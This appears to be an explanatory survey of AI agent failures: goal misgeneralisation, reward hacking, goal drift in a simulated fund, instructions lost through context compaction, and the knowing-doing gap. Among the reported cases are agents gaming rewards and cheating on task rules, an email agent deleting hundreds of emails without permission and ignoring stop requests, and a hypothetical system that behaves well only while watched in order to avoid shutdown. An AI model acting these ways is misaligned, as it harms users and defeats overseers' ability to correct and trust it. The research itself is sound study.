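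In another game, Keys and Chests, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had come to treat keys as something to collect for their own sake, not just as a means to the reward.

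In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent had learned to seek an object by its color or its shape. They trained the agent by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. When they then put it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this behavior was wrong depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

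### Failure of capability and failure of goal

An agent can also do badly in a new situation because its skills stop working. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with a CoinRun agent that receives images with altered contrast. The household robot would bump into the fridge if its skills failed, whereas with the wrong goal it drives smoothly to the sink and comes back with a jar.

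To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | *R*) · η(*R*), summed over possible goals *R*

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | *d*) · η(*d*), summed over possible fixed rules *d*

p_agent is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal, and p_device is its probability if the system is mechanically following some rule that turns each observation into a move. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone has seen the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is, on average, greater than p_device. The same calculation indicates which goal fits the path best.

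Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on a 20 × 20 grid. When a path led straight to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had since moved, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. The probability was only about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it crossed the old route. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to say how plausible each goal was to begin with.

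Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that applies to any learning system. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the behaviour in the new setting is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal there, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would quickly get it to succeed. This second condition excludes some cases that Langosco and colleagues would include. If an agent runs past the coin because it can recognise coins only next to a wall, and would take a long time to learn to recognise them elsewhere, Shah and colleagues would say that it lacks a capability.

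The distinction affects what engineers should fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which results are good. Improving the first would usually make the agent more competent in new surroundings. But if the second is biased towards the wrong results, a better model of the world helps the agent bring them about.

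### Examples outside the coin game

Shah and colleagues found one case in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, in a three-dimensional world with obstacles. It could observe its reward, which rose with each correct sphere and fell with each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing reward. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, and would have lost much less reward if it had been worse at following. By comparison, when they turned its images upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and lost almost no reward.

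Their language-model example used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion adjustable weights. They showed it ten sample dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 and the computer asks for each unknown before answering. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after being told. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but "ask at least one question, then answer" fits all ten samples just as well. Nobody had changed Gopher's weights, so a few examples in a prompt can cause the problem too.

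An agent's own actions can cause the change that makes two goals call for different behavior. In another of their games, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. When they let it run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, which had rarely happened in training, and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

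Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples can't show how common the problem is in practice.

### Language models that learned to choose option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) repeated CoinRun with language models and exam questions. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of ten small and medium-sized models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The correct answer was always option A for one version, while its position varied for the other. Both versions got a reward for choosing the correct option and using the right format, so every reward was accurate. They then tested both versions on 135 new questions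 with the correct answers in random positions.

Many of the models trained with the answer at A chose A almost regardless of the question. Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion weights) chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. The version trained on varied answer positions got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% after ordinary training. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because one of those Qwen models, with 7 billion weights, is slightly smaller than the Llama model.

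The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and the reasoning often reached the correct number just before the model picked A. The table gives the share of test questions on which GPT-4.1-mini, which Mishra and colleagues used as a judge, found this kind of mismatch. The last column is for models trained first with the answer at A and then for 200 more steps with the answer in varied positions.

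| Model | Varied positions | Always A | Always A, then varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number in the reasoning and compared it with the choice, gave lower mismatch rates, such as 19% of questions instead of 66% for Qwen2.5-3B. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both methods showed a large rise.

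The order of training may be part of the explanation. Models first learned to give only a letter, then to give a letter followed by reasoning, and finally to reason before giving a letter. By the last stage, a model could already have learned to choose A without reasoning. But the versions with varied positions went through the same three stages and seldom showed the mismatch, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

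These results fit two descriptions. If the model's goal is to choose A, its action follows that goal, and it can still do the arithmetic correctly, but the arithmetic no longer affects its choice. If its reasoning expresses its intention, its action departs from that intention, and the failure occurs later, between intention and action. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases from each other or from a model that can't do the arithmetic, because the answer is wrong in all three.

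The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, the versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had trained with the answer at A chose it 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for the others. Mishra and colleagues also gave the model a choice between honest work and something harmful. It chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when that option was A, and never when it was B. Anyone who saw only the first version of the question might have wrongly concluded that the model had come to favour harm.

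The models in this experiment learned to choose A from correct examples only. This differs from much of the research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated ones. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses that effect alongside goal misgeneralisation, and lists harmful advice among the kinds of training data that produce it. A model trained on harmful advice learns bad behaviour from its examples and then generalises it too widely.

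### When the reward itself is wrong

Designers can also reward the wrong thing, which is called *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. The result can look much the same to the person who wanted the cup. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a grid game in which the agent should complete laps. The agent receives one reward, while a second, hidden one measures what the designers want. Language models with 7 and 14 billion weights learned to exploit a loophole by going back and forth. They ended with about 22 points of visible reward and almost none of the hidden reward, when completing laps would have earned about 50.

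One can tell the two problems apart by using the training reward to score what the agent does in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues observe that an agent exploiting a bad reward scores well on it, but an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly. The lap-running models scored well on their training reward, while the CoinRun agent did not, because it kept missing the coins. Correcting the reward could therefore help with the laps, but the coin game's reward was already correct.

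This test requires knowing what reward the behavior would have received, which isn't always possible when the reward comes from people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected at first that the model had seen mostly innocent questions in training and had learned to be informative on any subject. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have approved of the tips. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

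*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an agent can have both a flawed reward and a learned goal that differs from the intended one. Suppose a household robot has learned to fetch whatever is beside the sink instead of a cup, and its designers also forgot to require that the cup be clean. Its owner could end up with a dirty jar. Correcting the reward would get her a clean jar, but the robot would still be fetching whatever is beside the sink.

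### Whether these agents have goals at all

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they have anything to do with goals. On this view, the CoinRun agent goes right out of habit, much as a person might drive towards the office on a Saturday. It doesn't want to reach the end of the level, so describing it as competently pursuing a wrong goal attributes a purpose to a simple reflex.

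Langosco and colleagues examined the network of their CoinRun agent, and some of what they found supports the sceptic. One output of the network, the *actor*, chooses the moves. The other, the *critic*, estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training program uses this estimate to judge the actor's moves. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated which pixels most affected the estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

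The researchers then replaced the wall with one the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The actor and the critic had learned different things from the same rewards, and neither had learned to value the coin. If a goal has to be a represented outcome that guides the agent's choices, the critic's estimate is an obvious place to look for it, but the agent's moves did not follow that estimate.

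The key-collecting agent's behaviour also gives the sceptic some support. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, an agent that acts in order to have keys should lose its reason to act once it is certain to have them, but this agent pursued keys it already had. It may have learned to approach pictures of keys, or it may have failed to understand that the ones in the corner were its own. "Always choose A" is even more like a habit, because choosing A brings about nothing else the model could be pursuing.

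However, the levels of CoinRun differ, and the agent has to time its jumps and avoid enemies to keep moving right, so the habit can't be a fixed series of movements. "Go right" also poorly describes the agent that looked for randomly placed yellow gems and the one that followed the anti-expert around obstacles. Both adjusted their movements to reach a target that could be anywhere. This resembles what Frankfurt called guidance, though one would have to disturb the agents halfway to test it.

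The probabilities that Langosco and colleagues calculated are weaker evidence against the sceptic than they seem. The fixed rules in their comparison could respond only to the kind of square directly in front of the agent. They left out richer rules that most people would still call habits, such as "from any square, take the next step towards the top right corner". They also constructed the paths themselves instead of taking them from a trained network. The calculation was meant to show that the definition can separate purposeful paths from aimless ones, and it does, but it cannot show that an agent represents its goal.

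Shah and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining goals through behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* instead proposes a broad notion of *internally-represented goals*, which would cover a network that does no explicit planning if something inside it plays the same role as a goal. Researchers can then investigate whether a particular network has such a representation. Alice's flight assistant shows that goal misgeneralisation need not involve a habit, because the assistant's goal consists of three numbers that anyone can read.

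The sceptic is probably right about option A and has a good case about CoinRun. Whether the agent has a habit or a goal affects what it is likely to do next. If someone blocks the usual way to the end of the level, an agent with a goal may find another way round, while one with only a habit will run into the obstacle. Forecasts of serious harm usually assume an agent with a goal. Shah and colleagues describe a programming assistant that has learned to make people click "merge" on its code, rather than to write code worth merging, and eventually finds that bribery works better. They call the story speculative and unlikely to happen as written. A habit of producing good-looking code would never lead to bribery. For the person who trained the CoinRun agent, though, the immediate failure is the same in both cases, because the agent has not collected the coin.

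### Remedies and their limits

Moving a few coins was enough to fix the problem in CoinRun, but sometimes a larger change is needed. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese anywhere in a larger and larger region around the corner, so going to the exact corner no longer always led to the cheese. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

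*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that cheese is worth 1 point and lies outside the corner in one maze out of every 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.999, while a perfect mouse averages 1. If training stops when the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop at the mouse that goes to the corner. The paper proves this more generally. Let α be the share of training situations in which the two goals require different behaviour, and let ε be how far from the best average training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy that training would accept pursues the wrong goal perfectly after the shift. The proof shows only that this can happen, since a network's inductive biases might favour the cheese.

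Their remedy is to train on *regret*, the difference between the reward that the agent gets in a situation and the most that any policy could get there:

regret(π, θ) = (highest achievable value in θ) − (value of π in θ)

Here π is the agent's policy and θ is a maze. A second program looks for mazes in which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but a regret of up to 1 when it is somewhere else. The second program therefore keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. Searching for mazes where the agent scores low would be less useful, because it might select mazes where no policy can do well, such as one with walls all around the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from those.

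Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible average return on any mixture of mazes the program can generate. Existing training methods only approximately minimise worst-case regret. In their experiments on grid mazes, ordinary training on randomly chosen mazes produced goal misgeneralisation. The regret-based methods, especially the more advanced ones, were more robust but still sometimes failed.

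The guarantee assumes that the program can generate situations where the goals lead to different behavior, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Both assumptions are reasonable for a simulated maze but much less so for an assistant that will work in the open world. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. Many other things stay constant throughout any training period, and designers would have to guess which will change.

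Retraining a model after the problem appears has had mixed results. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, 200 further steps with varied answer positions almost eliminated the mismatch in Qwen2.5-3B but left much of it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the MMLU questions, two of the three retrained copies of the smaller model still chose A about 84% of the time. A model that looks repaired on mathematics may still have the old preference on other subjects, so engineers need to test it on subjects that the retraining did not cover.

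Each step of a model's reasoning can be scored to try to catch a wrong goal early. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model agents, finds that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The models that chose A show the difficulty even within mathematics, because their written steps were often correct and a program that scored only those steps would have given them high scores.

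Another approach is for the agent to keep every goal that fits the training examples and ask a person when those goals lead to different actions. Alice's assistant would have found both sets of weights, noticed that they led to different flights, and asked her which she preferred. Shah and colleagues warn that such an agent may ask far too often if it acts only when all the candidate goals lead to the same action. Finding all the candidates is also a hard computational problem for large networks.

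Most of these methods rely on people seeing the agent in a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that would defeat these methods. It knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves, so it acts as intended for as long as they might notice misbehaviour. It would receive the same rewards as a system with the right goal. They suggest looking for evidence in the system's internal computation that it knows its designers would object, but add that training against such evidence might produce a system that hides it.

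## When an agent loses its goal or its place during a long task

An agent can start a task with the right goal and a sound plan and lose both before it finishes. Suppose the owner of the household robot asks it to collect and wash every dirty cup in the house, but to stay out of the nursery because the baby is asleep. The job takes hundreds of steps, and the robot may drop a cup or lose track of which rooms it has searched. Or it may still be collecting cups competently after an hour but open the nursery door, because the instruction about the baby no longer affects what it does.

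Language-model agents are prone to these problems because of how they keep track of a task. The model can rely only on its *context*, which is the text it reads each time it chooses a token, and any files it can reopen. The context contains its instructions, its earlier actions and the replies from its tools. The agent's mistakes also go into the context, and instructions can drop out of it.

### How small errors add up

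Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Setting this equal to *s*, the chance of success that the user wants, gives the longest task the agent can manage:

*t* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% chance of completing the whole task (*s* = 0.5), an agent that gets 99% of its steps right can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 693. If the user wants a 90% chance of success, the more accurate agent can manage only about 105 steps.

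Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it lets an agent manage a task ten times as long. They suggest that the same arithmetic could underlie the rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR tracks.

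Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. If all of the robot's errors occur in one house out of every hundred, where a shiny floor interferes with its cameras, its average accuracy is still 99%, but it completes all 69 steps in 99 houses out of 100 instead of half of them. It can also correct some errors, for example by backing out of the wrong room. But an early mistake can put an agent in situations that it handles badly. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how this makes further mistakes more likely. For example, a robot that leaves a cupboard door open may have to steer around it, which it may never have practised.

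Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends largely on whether it notices it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that misread the result of an early computer command and go on reasoning as if the command had worked. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test that takes place in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment reported, though often after much trial and error. They did worse at preparing for later stages and remembering small final steps, where no error message prompted them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail at long tasks mainly because they can't see their first error, rather than because they make errors often.

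### Measuring execution on its own

An agent that fails a long task may have had a bad plan or lacked some knowledge. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that rules out both. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the correct answers are 12 and then 7. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so it only has to carry out the steps.

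The models tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion weights, and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the running total up to date.

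Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported. An old mistake therefore could not by itself make a later turn wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, so the models were becoming more error-prone, contrary to the formula's assumption that *p* is constant.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

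The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors to the history reduced it further.

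The two effects responded differently to model size. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training on text, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation, and after a long run of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. The same tendency lets a model learn from examples in its prompt, as Gopher did when ten sample dialogues led it to ask a needless question. A self-conditioning model's next action depends on its earlier actions as well as its goal.

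Reasoning stopped earlier errors from lowering accuracy in models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success rather than likely text, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. When ordinary models were asked to reason step by step, their accuracy still fell as errors accumulated.

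Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once and required 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers without reasoning. Of the 2025 reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176.

Adding numbers from a dictionary is far simpler than most work that people give to agents, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed attempts at three more realistic tests. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants; 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop; and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These figures are rough, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be copying its earlier behaviour or may have no better idea.

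### Goal drift in a trading simulation

An agent may also carry out each step well while gradually departing from its assigned goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent at the start of the context either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months, in which the agent could buy and sell stocks. The stocks were either profitable and polluting or clean and unprofitable, so the agent could not serve both goals.

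In one version, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns, but none directly told it to change its goal. In another, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary means to its main goal of cutting emissions. It then had to notice when the fund reached a certain size, start buying clean stocks and sell the polluting ones.

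The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no temporary goal:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if the difference is negative

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the share in the test run. If the agent invested 80% of the budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its score is 0.2. A separate score for *drift through inaction* measured how much of the portfolio the agent left in polluting stocks that it should have sold.

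All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted under pressure when their instructions simply stated the goal. With profit as the goal, their drift scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest, both scoring above 0.9. Also telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions greatly reduced drift in every model, most of all in the more capable ones.

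Even with these stronger instructions, most models had trouble returning to their main goal after pursuing a temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs. But in the hardest condition, with 64 steps of seeking profit followed by pressure to continue, it failed to sell many of the old stocks and scored 0.72 for inaction. The other models also tended to drift more through inaction than through action.

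At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state its goal. The models that drifted most were also the most likely to state a goal other than the assigned one. GPT-4o mini did so in most runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. In many of these cases, the agent may still have been acting on a goal, but no longer the one in its instructions. It is also possible that the agent inferred its stated goal from the record of its own trades in its context.

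### What makes the goal drift

Much of the drift appears to come from the record of profit-seeking in the context, rather than from the complexity of the portfolio or the instruction getting further away as the context grows. To test the effect of distance, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly all cases. To test the effect of the portfolio, they kept the original one but removed everything except the instructions from the context. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the earlier phase.

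The researchers suspect that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier actions, much as Sinha's models continued a pattern of errors. In a further test, they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings. Later drift scores rose with the number of random strings in the context, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and copying random strings differs from copying a series of investments. The researchers call this test only suggestive.

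In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the simulation with newer models, the latest from 2025. Under pressure alone, all of them except the old GPT-4o mini stuck to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Drift can therefore pass from a weaker agent to a stronger one that would not have drifted by itself, which matters when several agents share a task.

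Some of the models that took over seemed to have identified the right goal. After a long temporary phase, they put new money into the correct stocks but did not sell the old ones. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions halfway through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal without reasoning, but usually switched when it reasoned first. A model's general tendency to put the developer's instructions above the user's did not predict how well it resisted drift.

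The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models recovered much better from a bad history. Their assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. An agent that gives in to this pressure may be acting on a preference from training rather than forgetting its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) similarly found that three models abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected either one. Violations also tended to increase over time, so a check at the start of a task could miss them.

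### Instructions that drop out of the context

In the trading simulation, the instructions stayed in the context throughout. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure, in which a rule loses influence while the model can still read it, from one in which the rule disappears. Rules disappear because a model can read only a limited amount of text, called its *context window*. When an agent approaches this limit, the software that runs it usually starts *compaction*, in which a model writes a summary, the software deletes the original text, and the agent continues from the summary.

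In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked the AI assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In a post reproduced by Willison, she wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that she had to intervene physically to stop it. Compaction was Yue's own diagnosis, and it may be incomplete, because the loss of her first instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept running commands after she sent several messages telling it to stop.

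In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of the model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it received a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the rule survived (8%). Losing the rule therefore seems to have caused most of the deletions. When the researchers restated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions out of 100. In at least one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam instead of suggesting deletions, which could help explain why restating the rule didn't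 always work.

They also inserted various similar rules into conversations of around 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of these rules. The methods generally kept rules more often when the conversation was shorter or when the rules appeared near its end.

The most capable models of early 2026 lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate a computer program under three rules. The agents could not copy the program, use the internet or build on the original. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.51 of these rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. The average number of missing rules also rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to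 1.93 at the tenth, because each summary drew on the previous one and nothing restored a missing rule.

A task score can hide this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened early and often or late and rarely. An agent can usually recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule about what not to do may exist only in the context. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue the task. The household robot's summary might list the finished rooms and washed cups, which is enough for it to continue, but leave out the rule about the nursery.

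In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of users' instructions, a far higher share than in Wang's tests. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and placed a rule only once, at the start of an artificial conversation. The artificial placement can't explain the whole difference, because Wang's team also tested rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

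An agent may break a rule before losing track of it, so the loss need not be the cause. In the experiment on recreating programs, agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to include it in the summary, so the cheating could have caused the loss.

### Remedies and how well they work

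Since errors in the context lead to new ones, engineers can try removing the old errors. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, and the model stayed accurate for longer. The method suits this task, which was to keep a running total, because the latest total contains all the history the model needs. It would not suit a robot searching a building, because a robot that kept only its last few steps would have no record of the rooms it had searched before then.

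*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) emphasises that removing an error from the record does not undo its effects. If the robot has left a cup on the stairs and its log no longer mentions the cup, the robot may trip over it. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which agents that retried without any record of a failed step were the most likely to repeat it, and were no more successful. Some systems avoid this by restoring both the context and the environment to an earlier state, which can work for a folder of files but not for a broken cup.

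In Sinha's experiments, asking models to check their own totals helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Writing down a count may be more useful for an agent that loses its place. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a written counter stayed accurate, whereas models in an earlier study lost count when they had to keep track of the round without writing it down.

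Wang and colleagues tested whether a separate list of rules could keep an agent from losing its instructions. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages, copied any rules into the list and added the list to each summary. It kept 90–95% of the rules across three kinds of conversation. The researchers then gave the main model two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the rule. The main model chose correctly 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, which is close to guessing.

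An agent may disobey a rule even when the rule stays in its context, as happened in the 13 sessions with unauthorised deletions. Where a mistake would be hard to undo, engineers could instead have the email program block all deletions until the owner clicks a button. That safeguard would not depend on what the model's summary contained, though Wang and colleagues did not test it.

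## When an agent identifies the right action and takes another

An agent that disobeys a rule in its context may have stopped taking the rule into account. It is harder to explain why an agent would write down the right next step and then take a different one. The household robot might write that the cup is in the kitchen and that it should go there, then drive to the bedroom, even though its goal hasn't drifted and its wheels work. The knowing-doing gap is how often this happens. To measure it, researchers need one score for what the agent knows and another for what it does. Published figures range from under 1% to nearly 80%, partly because researchers score "knowing" in different ways.

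### Choosing between buttons

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem about choosing under uncertainty, to measure the gap between identifying the right action and taking it. The agent sees a row of coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know, and the agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. If it keeps pressing the best button it has found so far, it may never find a better one, but testing the others may reduce its total reward.

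The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose weights are public, to use a well-known method called *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. The method scores every button and presses the one with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the agent has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the agent knows little about. After 11 presses, a button pressed seven times with an average of 0.92 scores 1.75, and one pressed four times with an average of 0.49 scores 1.59. A button the agent has never pressed has an infinite score, so the agent must try it first.

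In each of 64 games, the model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and choose a button. Schmied and colleagues counted its reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest really did have the highest score, even if its figures were wrong, because the model was bad at square roots and logarithms. They called an action *optimal* if the model pressed the highest-scoring button and *greedy* if it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

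The model's reasoning was correct in 87% of decisions. In those cases, it pressed the optimal button 21% of the time and the greedy one, meaning the best button tried so far, 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices, so the exact figure is uncertain. The greedy and optimal buttons can differ only while at least one button remains untried, so every press counted as greedy was a failure to try a new button.

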